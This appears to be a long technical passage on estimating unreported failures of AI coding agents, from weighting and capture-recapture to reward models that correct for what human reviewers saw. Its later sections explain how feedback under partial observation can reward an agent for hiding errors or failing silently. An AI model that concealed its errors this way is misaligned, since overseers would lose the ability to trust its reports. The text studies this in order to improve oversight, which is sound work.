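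### Rain forecasts with known selection probabilities

A recent weather study shows what weighting can do when the probabilities are exact. Heavy rain is rare, so developers of short-range forecasting models often train and test them on datasets with far more rain than actual weather. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects a model that uses satellite pictures to predict radar images of rain over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead.

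They drew a rain-heavy training set from 6.2 million candidate samples. A completely dry sample had a 0.4% chance of selection, and the chance rose with the amount of rain, up to 100%. The team selected 425,713 samples this way and recorded the selection probability of each. They also drew a representative set of the same size, giving every candidate an equal chance. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies on a rain-heavy test set and a representative one.

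The table shows how often each model forecast at least light rain, divided by how often it occurred. A perfect score is 1, and a higher number means the model forecast rain too often.

| Model | Representative test set | Rain-heavy test set | Rain-heavy test set, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rain-heavy data | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| Trained on representative data | 1.38 | 0.59 | 1.37 |

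Both models forecast light rain too often in realistic weather, but on the rain-heavy test set both appeared to forecast it too rarely. False alarms tend to occur in mostly dry samples, and selecting for rain had removed most of those. Weighting each remaining sample by one divided by its selection probability recovered the scores for realistic weather almost exactly.

The mistaken diagnosis would have led developers to make the model worse. The researchers varied guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the forecast follows the satellite input. Raising it from 1 to 4 moved the light-rain score of the model trained on rain-heavy data from 0.69 to 0.94 on the rain-heavy test set, an apparent improvement. On the representative set, the score rose from 1.54 to 2.06, and the model now forecast the heaviest category of rain more than six times as often as it occurred. The reweighted scores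 again matched the representative ones, so they would have shown developers that the change made the forecasts worse.

In theory, selection by outcome distorts training just as much. If p(y | x) is the true chance of weather y given satellite picture x, and a(y) is the chance of selecting a sample with that weather, an ideal model trained on the selected samples learns

p_train(y | x) = a(y) × p(y | x) / Z(x)

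where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose it rains after 20% of pictures of a certain kind, and the selection keeps half of the rainy samples but only 0.4% of the dry ones. Rain then follows 97% of the pictures that remain, so an ideal model would forecast a 97% chance of rain. A test set selected in the same way would confirm that forecast.

The real models showed only part of this effect. Training on representative data removed about 30% of the excess light-rain forecasts, and the rest came from the model itself. Both models forecast moderate and heavy rain too rarely, but the one trained on rain-heavy data came closer to the right amount and located rain more accurately. Metzl and colleagues therefore call training on rain-heavy data a trade-off, but insist that testing and tuning should reflect real conditions. They trained only one model on each set, so the size of the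 training set's effect is less certain than the size of the test set's effect.

Weighting worked because the researchers had chosen the selection probabilities and because every sample had some chance of selection. They note that it cannot correct SEVIR, a widely used benchmark that does not meet those conditions. User reports do not meet them either, but an audit can (see "Auditing a random sample and scoring the report separately").

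### Doubly robust estimation

When the probabilities are uncertain, an analyst can combine weighting with predictions of the outcomes. Let mᵢ be the predicted chance that task i fails, yᵢ its actual outcome (1 for a failure and 0 for a success) and pᵢ the chance that somebody checks it. Then

estimated failures = Σ mᵢ over all tasks + Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ over the checked tasks

The first sum is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the errors found in the checked tasks. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

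The table applies this to the earlier example, in which reviewers check 400 of 500 Python tasks and find 40 failures, and check 100 of 500 C++ tasks and find 50. The true failure rates are 10% for Python and 50% for C++.

| What the analyst assumes | Prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right probabilities, but an 18% failure rate for both languages | 180 | −40 + 160 | 300 |
| Right failure rates, but a 50% chance of a check for both languages | 300 | 0 + 0 | 300 |
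| Both of these mistakes | 180 | −64 + 64 | 180 |

In this example, the chance of a check depends only on the language, which is recorded. Double robustness is harder to achieve when that chance depends on the outcome. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) constructs an estimator for that case, but it requires a correct model of how strongly the outcome affects the chance that it is missing. If that model is correct, only one of the two remaining models has to be correct as well. The method also needs some recorded successes. A bug tracker contains only failures, so a model trained on its entries alone would predict that every task fails.

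### Selection models

Economists often see an outcome only for people who made a certain choice. For instance, they see wages only for people who have jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a correction for such data and applied it to women's labour supply. The correction uses one equation for the outcome and another for whether the outcome is recorded, and allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated.

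In the standard version, which Toomet and Henningsen (2008) set out in *Sample Selection Models in R*, those unexplained parts follow a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For cases that all have the same chance of being recorded,

average recorded outcome = true average + k × λ

Here k measures how strongly recording favours high outcomes. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, depends only on the share of cases recorded. It is 0.35 when 80% of cases are recorded and 1.40 when 20% are.

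To separate the true average from k, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether a case is recorded but not its outcome. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. In AI review, a randomly assigned workload could serve. Suppose reviewers score agent A's programs from 0 to 100 but tend to skip the messy ones, especially when they are busy. Those with a light workload score 80% of their programs and give an average of 63.5. Those with a heavy workload score only 20% and give an average of 74. The formula then gives two equations:

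63.5 = true average + 0.35k

74 = true average + 1.40k

The solution is k = 10 and a true average of 60. With equal numbers of programs in the two groups, the plain average of the recorded scores would be 65.6.

Most of this answer comes from data, but part of it depends on assuming a bell curve. The busy reviewers score only the fifth of programs that people are most willing to score, and those average 74. The other reviewers also score the next three fifths, and their scores imply that those three average 60. Nobody scores the last fifth, so we assume from the curve's symmetry that it averages 46, as far below 60 as 74 is above it. If the skipped programs were mostly disasters and averaged 10, the true average would be about 53, but the recorded scores would be the same.

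Without a variable like workload, the correction depends entirely on the assumed curve. Toomet and Henningsen warn that such assumptions are usually hard to justify and that good exclusion restrictions are rare, because most things that affect whether a case is recorded also affect its outcome. Puhani (2000) reviewed simulation studies in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* and found that ordinary regression on the recorded cases is more robust than the correction when λ nearly duplicates the other variables in the outcome equation. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of the method's use in criminology, lists its application to yes-or-no outcomes as a common error. A developer with success-or-failure verdicts would need a version designed for them.

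### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is related to the outcome but, once the outcome is fixed, has no further connection with whether anyone records that outcome. The analyst must also have the variable's value for every case. Miao and colleagues give the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers did not return their assessments, perhaps depending on what they thought of the child, but the researchers had a parent's report for every child. A parent's view is likely to agree with the teacher's, but it probably does not affect whether a teacher with a given opinion fills in the form.

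For a coding agent, the shadow variable could be an automated code checker that runs on every task and whose warnings reviewers never see. Suppose reviewers record verdicts on 560 of agent A's 700 successes and 150 of its 300 failures, and leave the other 290 tasks blank. The recorded failure rate is 150 in 710, or 21%. The checker gives a warning on 60% of the recorded failures, 10% of the recorded successes and 104 of the blank tasks. If f of the blank tasks are failures, then

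0.6f + 0.1 × (290 − f) = 104

The solution is f = 150, which brings the total to the correct 300. Miao and colleagues show that this always works when both the outcome and the shadow variable have two possible values and the assumptions hold. It can fail if the outcome has more values than the shadow variable. For example, a team that wanted to distinguish successes, minor failures and serious failures could not rely on a checker that only outputs yes or no.

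The riskier assumption is that the checker's warning rate is the same for recorded and unrecorded failures. Software tools and human reviewers may both detect crashes more easily than wrong totals. Suppose the checker warns about 90% of visible failures and 30% of silent ones, which is still 60% overall, and reviewers record 120 visible failures and 30 silent ones. The warning rate among recorded failures is then 78%, and only 77 of the blank tasks have a warning. The same calculation gives f = 71 and an estimated total of 221 failures. A checker that looks for something unrelated to visibility would be better, even if it detected fewer failures.

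If a record lists only failures, the team can't use it to calculate the rate of false warnings, because that calculation requires successes. The team could instead estimate the rate by running the checker on similar programs that it knows are correct. If the rate were 10%, the team could then solve the equation for all 850 tasks that have no report.

### Repeated independent observers

The earlier estimate of 221 failures for agent A, from two teams' overlapping lists, used a method called capture-recapture. The name comes from biology, where researchers catch and mark some animals and then see how many of a later catch have marks. If reviewers find n₁ and n₂ failures, with m in common, then

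estimated failures = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 60 failures, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The formula estimates 100 failures in total. The two lists contain 80 different failures, so about 20 are on neither. When m is small, analysts often use Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 99 here. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), researchers have estimated the defects left after a software inspection this way since work by Eick and colleagues.

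As with the two teams, the estimate is too low if some failures are easier to notice than others, and the error can be large. Suppose that there are 100 failures, and each reviewer has a 0.9 probability of catching each of 50 easy ones and a 0.1 probability of catching each of the other 50. On average, each reviewer finds 50 failures, and 41 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of 50 × 50/41, or about 61. Together the reviewers have found 59, so they would conclude that only two remain, when 41 do. Their overlap is high because both catch most of the easy failures, which makes the search look nearly complete.

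The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers divide the work between them, or one skips whatever the other has reported, because their lists then overlap too little. With only two lists, the data cannot show whether the estimate is too high or too low. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, explains that the total cannot be worked out without an assumption that limits the dependence between the lists. The software assumes that the lists are independent among cases with the same recorded features, though they may be dependent overall. That helps if the features show which failures are hard to notice.

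Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the idea on AI agents' logs. The test system replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate program counted every action. In the main condition, the services that collect two of the logs failed together for 15 to 45 seconds during each run. On average, 7% of a run's actions appeared in no log. Theodoro estimated this number by comparing the two logs, treated as one list, with the changes visible in the final state of the system:

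missing actions = (seen only in the final state × seen only in the logs) / seen in both

The 95% interval around the estimate contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting all of these as misses would lower the result to 269 of 300. When the estimate used only the two logs, which failed at the same moments, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. These two-log estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

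An earlier simulation in the same study was closer to agent A's problem. Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that could not be inferred from the final state. The share of intervals containing the true count fell to 18.7%, but the intervals hardly widened. Because the problem was not visible in the output, Theodoro recommends checking the design of the logging system instead.

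Occupancy models are a close relative that ecologists use when they visit the same sites several times to see whether a species lives there. For an AI team, each task is a site and each review a visit. If a share ψ of tasks contain a failure and every review detects it with probability p, the chance that K reviews of a task find nothing is

(1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − p)^K

Fitting the model to the two teams' reports on agent A's 1,000 tasks gives p = 0.68 and ψ = 0.22. The estimate is again 221 failures, because this model also assumes that every failure is equally easy to detect.

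Some models drop that assumption. *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models* (2020) compares a model with a single detection probability to models with two, three and an open-ended number of groups. The models with multiple groups need more than two reviews per task, because two reviews give only three counts, too few to estimate the size and detectability of each group.

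Even many reviews may not be enough to estimate the total, since earlier studies suggested that no method can do so reliably when some cases are easier to catch than others. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of cases whose chance of being caught exceeds some threshold. In their simulations, this gave a smaller error than the usual estimators, even as an estimate of the total. A software team could report that A has about 150 failures that a typical reviewer would catch, and state that the figure leaves out failures that are harder to catch.

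### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

Machine-learning researchers have studied how to train a classifier from records that contain only positive examples. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to find proteins missing from a database of those involved in sending signals across cell membranes. The database gave them examples of proteins that belonged in it, but no examples of proteins that didn't.

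Their method starts by training a model to predict whether a case is on the list. Let g(x) be the predicted chance that a case with features x is listed, and let c be the chance that a true positive is listed. If c is the same for every positive, then

chance that the case is positive = g(x) / c

This is because only positive cases can be listed, so g(x) is the chance that a case is positive multiplied by c, the chance that a positive case is listed. Since c is constant, g(x) also ranks cases correctly even when c is unknown. To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average g(x) over listed cases that they left out of training. In an artificial example with 20% of positives listed, 20 such cases gave an estimate of 0.193. The method is exact only if the features of every listed case make it certain to be positive. Otherwise, g(x) for those cases is smaller than c on average.

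Agent A violates the assumption of a constant c. Suppose a model can recognise each kind of failure from the code and has learned the reporting pattern perfectly. It gives visible failures a score of 0.8, silent failures 0.2 and successes 0. The record contains 120 visible failures and 30 silent ones, so the estimate of c is

(120 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2) / 150 = 0.68

The true average is 0.5. Dividing the 150 reports by 0.68 gives 221 failures, the same as the estimate from two teams, because easy failures dominate both calculations. The individual predictions are worse. A task that certainly contains a silent failure gets a probability of 0.2/0.68, or 29%, and one that certainly contains a visible failure gets 118%, which is impossible. A careful team would notice this, because if c were constant, no score should exceed it by more than estimation error.

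*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that listed cases are often the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) lets the chance of listing depend on a case's recorded features. The formula then divides g(x) by a separate probability for each kind of case, and agent A's failures would all get the correct score of 1. But the analyst has to find those probabilities or make further assumptions about them, which is the same difficulty that inverse probability weighting has.

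### Bounds

An analyst who cannot defend a precise reporting probability can calculate the range of answers consistent with the record. The economist Charles Manski is the best-known advocate of this approach. If no reports are false, agent A's record alone is consistent with any failure rate from 15% to 100%.

A weak assumption narrows the range considerably. If reviewers notice every kind of failure with probability at least 0.2, then 150 reports imply at most 150/0.2 = 750 failures, and the range is 15% to 75%. This treats 150 as the average number of reports, but reviewers might by chance have reported fewer than average, so a cautious team would raise the upper limit to about 87%.

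Separate limits for each kind of failure help more. Suppose the team is confident that reviewers notice between 60% and 90% of visible failures and between 10% and 40% of silent ones. Then A has between 133 (120/0.9) and 200 (120/0.6) visible failures, and between 75 (30/0.4) and 300 (30/0.1) silent ones. The total lies between 208 and 500, or 21% to 50% of tasks. Most of the remaining width comes from silent failures, so further checking would be most useful there.

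Bounds can also prevent a wrong choice between agents. If each failure has at least a 0.2 probability of being reported, agent B's 70 reports imply a failure rate between 7% and 35%. This overlaps with agent A's range of 15% to 75%, so the reports do not show that B is better, even though B has fewer than half as many reports as A.

In the Slovenian survey, the range was 21 percentage points wide. Counting every unknown answer as a "no" gave 69.4% in favour of independence, and counting them all as "yes" gave 90.4%. The actual result of 88.5% fell within this range, whereas the lowest estimate from the nine models was more than 14 percentage points too low.

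Analysts can also put limits on other assumptions. Theodoro recalculated the estimates of missing log entries while allowing some dependence between the lists, letting the true number be up to 1.5 times what the formula for independent lists gives. The resulting intervals contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs and were about a quarter wider than the original ones. However, Theodoro chose that limit after seeing the results, and it would be far too small for the two reviewers who missed 41 of 100 failures, which is about 20 times the formula's estimate of two. A range can be trusted only as far as the limits assumed in calculating it, and with no minimum reporting probability, the upper limit for agent A is again 100%.

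### The methods compared

| Method | What the analyst must know | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | The chance that each recorded case had of being recorded | Small errors in low probabilities cause large errors in the total, and cases with no chance of being recorded stay invisible |
| Doubly robust estimation | Either those chances or a good prediction of each outcome, plus the effect of the outcome on recording if there is one | Both models are wrong, or the record contains no successes |
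| Selection model | A variable that affects recording but not the outcome, and the shape of the distributions | The cases nobody records do not follow the assumed curve |
| Shadow variable | A variable known for every case that is related to the outcome but not otherwise to recording | The variable detects the same easy failures that people report |
| Repeated observers | That the observers work independently and that failures of each kind are equally easy to find | Observers share blind spots, so the total is too low |
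| Positive and unlabelled learning | That every failure has the same reporting probability, or what the probability is for each kind | Obvious failures dominate the record, so hidden ones get low scores |
| Bounds | A minimum reporting probability, if the range is to be narrower than the record alone allows | The range is too wide to support a decision, or the assumed minimum is too high |

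## Reward models that account for what the human saw

An estimate of how many failures went unreported is enough to compare two agents, but training needs a score for every response. Researchers have proposed two ways to build the correction into the reward model that produces those scores, both of which need information that the feedback does not contain. One estimates how likely people are to give feedback on a response, and the other estimates what people believed had happened when they judged the response.

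### Separating liking from acting

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, builds on their model of copying, in which a user must both like an answer and act on that opinion. It trains two estimators that each take the request and the answer as input. One predicts y, the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other predicts t, the chance that the user acts on their opinion. The predicted chance that the user copies the answer is y × t.

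Each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether users liked it and whether they acted on it. A copied answer must be one that users both liked and acted on. An uncopied answer may belong to any of the other three groups, and the current values of y and t give the probability of each.

| Group | Probability, if the user did not copy | With y = 0.8 and t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, user acts | 0 | 0% |
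| Liked, user does not act | y(1 − t) / (1 − yt) | 75% |
| Disliked, user acts | (1 − y)t / (1 − yt) | 6% |
| Disliked, user does not act | (1 − y)(1 − t) / (1 − yt) | 19% |

Acting on a dislike means deliberately leaving the answer uncopied, so the last three groups look the same in the log.

ImplicitRM then uses these probabilities as if they were labels. Let w be the probability that the user liked the answer, which is 1 for a copied answer and 0.75 for the uncopied answer in the table. The loss for the preference estimator is the average over all answers of

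−[w log y + (1 − w) log(1 − y)]

This loss is smallest when y matches w. The other estimator's loss has the same form, but t replaces y, and w is replaced by the probability that the user acted. Each training step calculates y and t, works out the group probabilities, and then adjusts both estimators to reduce their losses while holding those probabilities fixed. When training ends, the preference estimator becomes the reward model.

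If the estimators find that users like friendly conversation but rarely copy it, an uncopied reply in a conversation counts as mostly good.

### Tests on simulated copying

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with explicit ratings. HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers with scores for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has answers to about 64,000 prompts with overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues with ratings of how harmful they are. The researchers split the ratings at the median into good and bad, simulated which answers users would copy, and trained reward models on the simulated copies. They then compared the models' predictions with the true labels of a test set.

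The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model would score 1.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of 14 other corrections | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The 14 other corrections include versions of inverse probability weighting, doubly robust estimation and learning from positive and unlabelled cases. Whether ImplicitRM outperforms them all depends on the error measure. It had the lowest root-mean-square error on all three datasets, but SelectMix, another correction, had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer (0.26 against 0.29) and UltraFeedback (0.17 against 0.20). ImplicitRM's gain over treating uncopied answers as bad was largest when users copied few of the good answers. On UltraFeedback,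 the difference in R² was about 0.65 when users copied a tenth of the good answers and about 0.10 when they copied nine tenths.

The researchers also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models. One of them, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, gave safe responses to 84% of the attacks in the HarmBench benchmark after training with the uncorrected reward, and to 93% after training with ImplicitRM. The best competing method reached 91%. These figures do not show whether the trained models were still useful, because the judge, another language model, counted any refusal as safe and would have given 100% to a model that refused every request.

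The simulation also leaves out most of the problem that the method is meant to solve. Simulated users always act on a good answer and act on a bad one with probability 0.5. The researchers then hide or restore copies at random until a chosen share of the good answers has one. Every good answer therefore has the same chance of a copy, whereas in real use that chance varies. Elkan and Noto designed their much simpler correction for the case where the chance is equal.

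ImplicitRM assumes that liking and acting are independent given the request and the answer. The simulation also departs from this assumption, because its users act more often on good answers than on bad ones. This doesn't change the record, since a bad answer stays uncopied whether or not the user acts.

In one variant, the researchers froze the estimate of t, and R² fell on all three datasets. They take this as evidence that the chance of acting varies between answers. But a frozen estimator can't learn the right value even if that value is the same for every answer, so the drop is not evidence of variation.

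### The same copies from different preferences

Suppose users copy 20% of the answers of a certain kind. They may like 80% of these answers and copy 25% of the ones they like, or like 25% and copy 80% of those. Both explanations predict the same rate of copying, because the probability of the observed data depends only on the product of the two rates, y × t.

ImplicitRM's alternating updates can stop at any pair of y and t whose product is 0.2. At y = 0.8 and t = 0.25, the average of w is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. This average is the target for y, so y doesn't change. At y = 0.25 and t = 0.8, there is about a 6% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer, and the average of w is 0.25, so y again doesn't change.

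Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would calculate from users' true preferences. The proof assumes correct group probabilities, which come from y and t and can be correct only if y is. The theorem therefore shows that the method preserves the split between liking and acting if that split is already correct, but it doesn't show that the method will find the correct split.

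A neural network cannot choose y and t separately for every answer, which rules out some of the alternatives but not swapping the two estimators. Both estimators have the same design, the same input and the same form of loss, so the fit is equally good if they are swapped and the "preference" estimator predicts acting. The researchers do not specify an anchor that would prevent this, so the split depends on incidental things such as the random starting weights and when training stops.

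If the two estimators started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and stay equal. With a copying rate of 20%, both would end at the square root of 0.2, or about 0.447. Scores like this could beat the uncorrected method without separating whether users like an answer from whether they act on it. If users copied half of the answers that everyone likes, the uncorrected model would give those answers 0.5, while the square root would give them 0.71, closer to the true value of 1.

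The same arithmetic applies to agent A's bug reports, with "failed" in place of "liked" and "noticed" in place of "acted". Suppose the estimators can recognise each kind of failure from the code. Reviewers report 80% of crashes and 20% of silent failures. If the estimators stayed equal to each other, they would put the chance of failure at 0.894 for a crash and 0.447 for a silent failure, although the true chance is 1 for both. A silent failure would still earn 0.447 more reward than a crash, compared with 0.6 more without the correction.

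A developer can restrict the model by letting t depend only on the request. If users then copy one answer to a request 20% of the time and another 10%, they like the first twice as often, whatever t is. That ratio may be enough for training methods that compare several answers to the same request. The restriction would not help with agent A, because whether reviewers notice a failure depends on the code A wrote.

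A developer also cannot check the split by predicting copies that the model has not seen, because those too depend only on the product. The tornado researchers had the same difficulty with held-out counts. Wang and colleagues could measure the accuracy of y only because their datasets included the true ratings.

### Modelling what the reviewer believed

Lang and colleagues correct a different kind of feedback, a reviewer's choices between two logs. Their version of RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of what the reviewer thought happened, not of what actually happened.

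The learner assigns a trial reward to each state of the computer and adds these up to get the return of every possible history. For each log, it averages those returns, weighting each history by how likely the reviewer thinks it is to have produced the log. It predicts the reviewer's choices from the differences between these averages, then adjusts the rewards until the predictions match the real choices. The developer has to supply the reviewer's beliefs and a number for how consistently the reviewer picks the log they consider better.

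Even with unlimited choices and a perfectly known belief, this may not recover the true return. Theorem 5.2 of *When Your AIs Deceive You* states that a return function G̃ fits the choices exactly if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

G is the true return, and c is a constant that does not affect which policy is best. B averages returns according to the reviewer's belief, and its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero for every log. The image of Γ, im Γ, contains every return function that a learner can build by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the changes that belong to both sets the ambiguity. These changes alter the value of what happened without altering any of the reviewer's choices.

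Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a clean log means success. If a success is worth 1 and a silent failure 0, the reviewer's expected reward for a clean log is 0.9. It is also 0.9 if a success is worth 0.8 and a silent failure 1.8, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9. A learner with no other information could not rule out the second set of values, and an agent trained on those values would learn to fail silently.

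Other logs can supply the missing information, because a state must have the same reward in every history that includes it. In the NumPy example, where a quiet success and a skipped installation look the same, the learner can work out the value of skipping from three histories with unmistakable logs:

value of skipping = value of failing after Python − (value of failing without Python − value of doing nothing)

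If we leave out the value of Python, as before, this is −1 − (−1 − 0) = 0. At 90% trust, the ambiguous log looks worth 4.5, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5. At 10% trust, the log looks worth 0.5, so a quiet success must again be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5. The ambiguity is zero, and the learner recovers the true return at either level of trust.

The CUDA example has no such solution. Success looks the same whether the agent logs errors or hides them, so the reviewer's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. The true value of each is 10. But if the reviewer thinks they are equally likely, values of 0 for success with errors logged and 20 for success with errors hidden fit the reviewer's choices just as well, and an agent trained on those values would hide its errors.

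### Three successes in four cases

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four versions of these examples in which standard RLHF picks the wrong policy. They used an artificial reviewer whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. The penalty for concealment or verbose logging was 1, and NumPy installed successfully half the time.

| Case | Standard RLHF | With the reviewer's belief | Best policy |
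|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, installs half the time, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, installs one time in ten, 90% suspicion | Logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 10% trust | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases. The failure came from the ambiguity in the CUDA example, which let the learner overvalue success with hidden errors. The other CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck, so the theory explains only the two NumPy successes. In another example, they show that some returns consistent with the feedback lead to a policy even worse than the one standard RLHF would choose.

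A successful correction can also make the agent look worse to the reviewer. In the second CUDA case, the suspicious reviewer still rates stopping after installing the drivers at −4.4, compared with −2.5 for the behavior standard RLHF produces, so a team that judged the correction by the reviewer's approval would reject it.

In practice, developers will know a reviewer's beliefs only roughly. Theorem 5.4 covers this when the ambiguity is zero. If the assumed beliefs are off by at most a sufficiently small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most

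ρ × size of G × Q

where Q depends on the true beliefs and grows as they come closer to leaving an ambiguity. As with inverse probability weighting, small errors matter most when the probability is low. Suppose the reviewer's trust in the NumPy example is 90% but the developer assumes 80%. The learner will value a quiet success at 5.6 instead of 5 and still choose default logging. If trust is really 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the learner will value a quiet success at 2.5. A verbose success has an unmistakable log and is worth 4, so the learner will go back to verbose logging.

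### Beliefs about features

No reviewer has a probability in mind for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about features instead, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Each feature has a weight that reflects how much the reviewer cares about it:

true return = Σ weight × actual strength of the feature

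reviewer's score = Σ weight × strength the reviewer believes it has

The learner finds weights that explain the reviewer's scores, then applies them to the features that are really there.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer reads four pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one. Because the reviewer never believes that a hole is present, the scores are the same whatever weight holes have, and a learner could conclude that holes are good. Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece with a hole that the reviewer notices. Suppose working code is worth 5 and a hole subtracts 20. The reviewer scores the program with the overlooked hole at 5 and the one with the noticed hole at −15. The learner can infer the weight of −20 from the difference and give both programs −15.

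The true return is recoverable if the features of every possible history are weighted sums of the features that reviewers believe they see in different logs. This requires reviewers to notice each kind of possible flaw at least some of the time. Agent A's reviewers do so for silent failures, since they notice a fifth of them. But the learner also needs information about which failures they noticed and a way to detect the rest, and a developer who can reliably detect wrong totals has already solved much of the problem.

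Assumptions about the reward can make up for missing observations. In one example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button, but the observer sees the grid only from below. If the learner assumes that turning or mirroring the grid leaves the reward unchanged, it can recover the return. Without that assumption, some reward functions that fit the feedback are wrong.

The learner does not need to know exactly which features the reviewer uses. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of return and feedback that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the features. The developer would fit the weights to the activity produced by an imitation of the reviewer's understanding, then apply the same weights to that produced by the full record.

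The hardest part is the imitation. It must miss what the reviewer misses, and they offer three ideas for achieving this:

- Give the AI model only the material that the reviewer saw.
- Ask it to think like a typical human evaluator.
- Use an earlier, less capable version of the model.

A prompt may change the model's output without changing its internal representations, because some models encode a statement as false even when they output it as true. The proposal is theoretical, and the researchers present it as a starting point for experiments.

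The easiest approach to try is giving the reward model only what the reviewer saw. In the graphics-driver example, the developer would keep two logs of each run, the reviewer's copy and a complete one that includes the hidden errors. A standard reward model is trained on the complete log and learns not to penalise hidden errors, because reviewers never marked them down. A model trained on only the reviewer's copy learns from the visible errors that errors are bad. The developer then applies it to complete logs, where it may recognise the hidden errors too. This depends on the model generalising to longer logs that no reviewer has scored. It also doesn't help with wrong totals that reviewers could see but missed.

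With real reviewers, a team would have to record exactly what each person saw. Before each rating, it could also ask the reviewer what they think the agent did. The team could use the answers to model reviewers' beliefs, which may differ from person to person.

### Products and averages

These corrections run into versions of the confounding that the tornado researchers found.

| Record | What it determines | What it leaves open | What could settle it |
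|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado reports | True frequency × reporting probability | Whether a low count means few tornadoes or few witnesses | Cities where people report every tornado |
| Copied answers | Chance of liking × chance of acting | Whether users disliked an answer or did not bother to copy it | Some answers that users rate explicitly |
| Choices between logs | The average return of the histories that a reviewer thinks possible | How much each of those histories is worth | The reviewer's beliefs, and other logs that tell the histories apart |

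For tornadoes and copied answers, knowing one factor is enough to find the other, as long as the known factor is not zero. If users copy certain answers 20% of the time and a survey shows that they like 80% of those answers, the chance that they act on liking one is a quarter. For choices between logs, the known factor is the reviewer's belief, and the CUDA example shows that even knowing it perfectly may not be enough. Different histories can lead to the same belief, just as surveyors in open country can give the same F0 rating to weak tornadoes and to strong ones that hit nothing. Knowing how surveyors assign ratings does not reveal which of the tornadoes rated F0 were strong.

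The assumption about the grid, like the tornado researchers' assumption that true frequency does not follow population density, excludes explanations that would fit the record equally well. Each assumption is only as reliable as the outside knowledge behind it. Developers can get some of that knowledge by paying for a few complete observations. Lang and colleagues suggest that teams combine expensive judgments from people who see everything with cheaper judgments from people who see only part.

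## Auditing a random sample and scoring the report separately

An audit is a full check of what happened on a task, whether or not anyone reported a problem. If a developer picks tasks with a random number generator, they know each task's exact chance of being audited because they set it. The other corrections have to assume or estimate a similar number. The tornado researchers assumed that people in cities report everything, and ImplicitRM infers how often users act on their opinions from data that fit many answers. Random selection also doesn't depend on how well a failure is hidden, so a task with a wrong total is as likely to be audited as one that crashed.

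### An audit of agent A

Before anyone looks at a task, the team writes down what counts as a failure. For agent A, a task might fail if its program gives a wrong answer on any of 20 inputs that someone picked without seeing the code. Without a written rule, auditors tend to count the failures that are easy to notice, and reviewers already report most of those.

Reviewers reported failures on 150 of A's 1,000 tasks. In this example they never report a failure that did not happen, so the team accepts those reports and only sorts them into 120 visible failures and 30 silent ones. Next, it draws 85 of the other 850 tasks at random, so each has a 10% chance of being audited. Real users do file mistaken reports, so a team would usually audit some of the reported tasks too.

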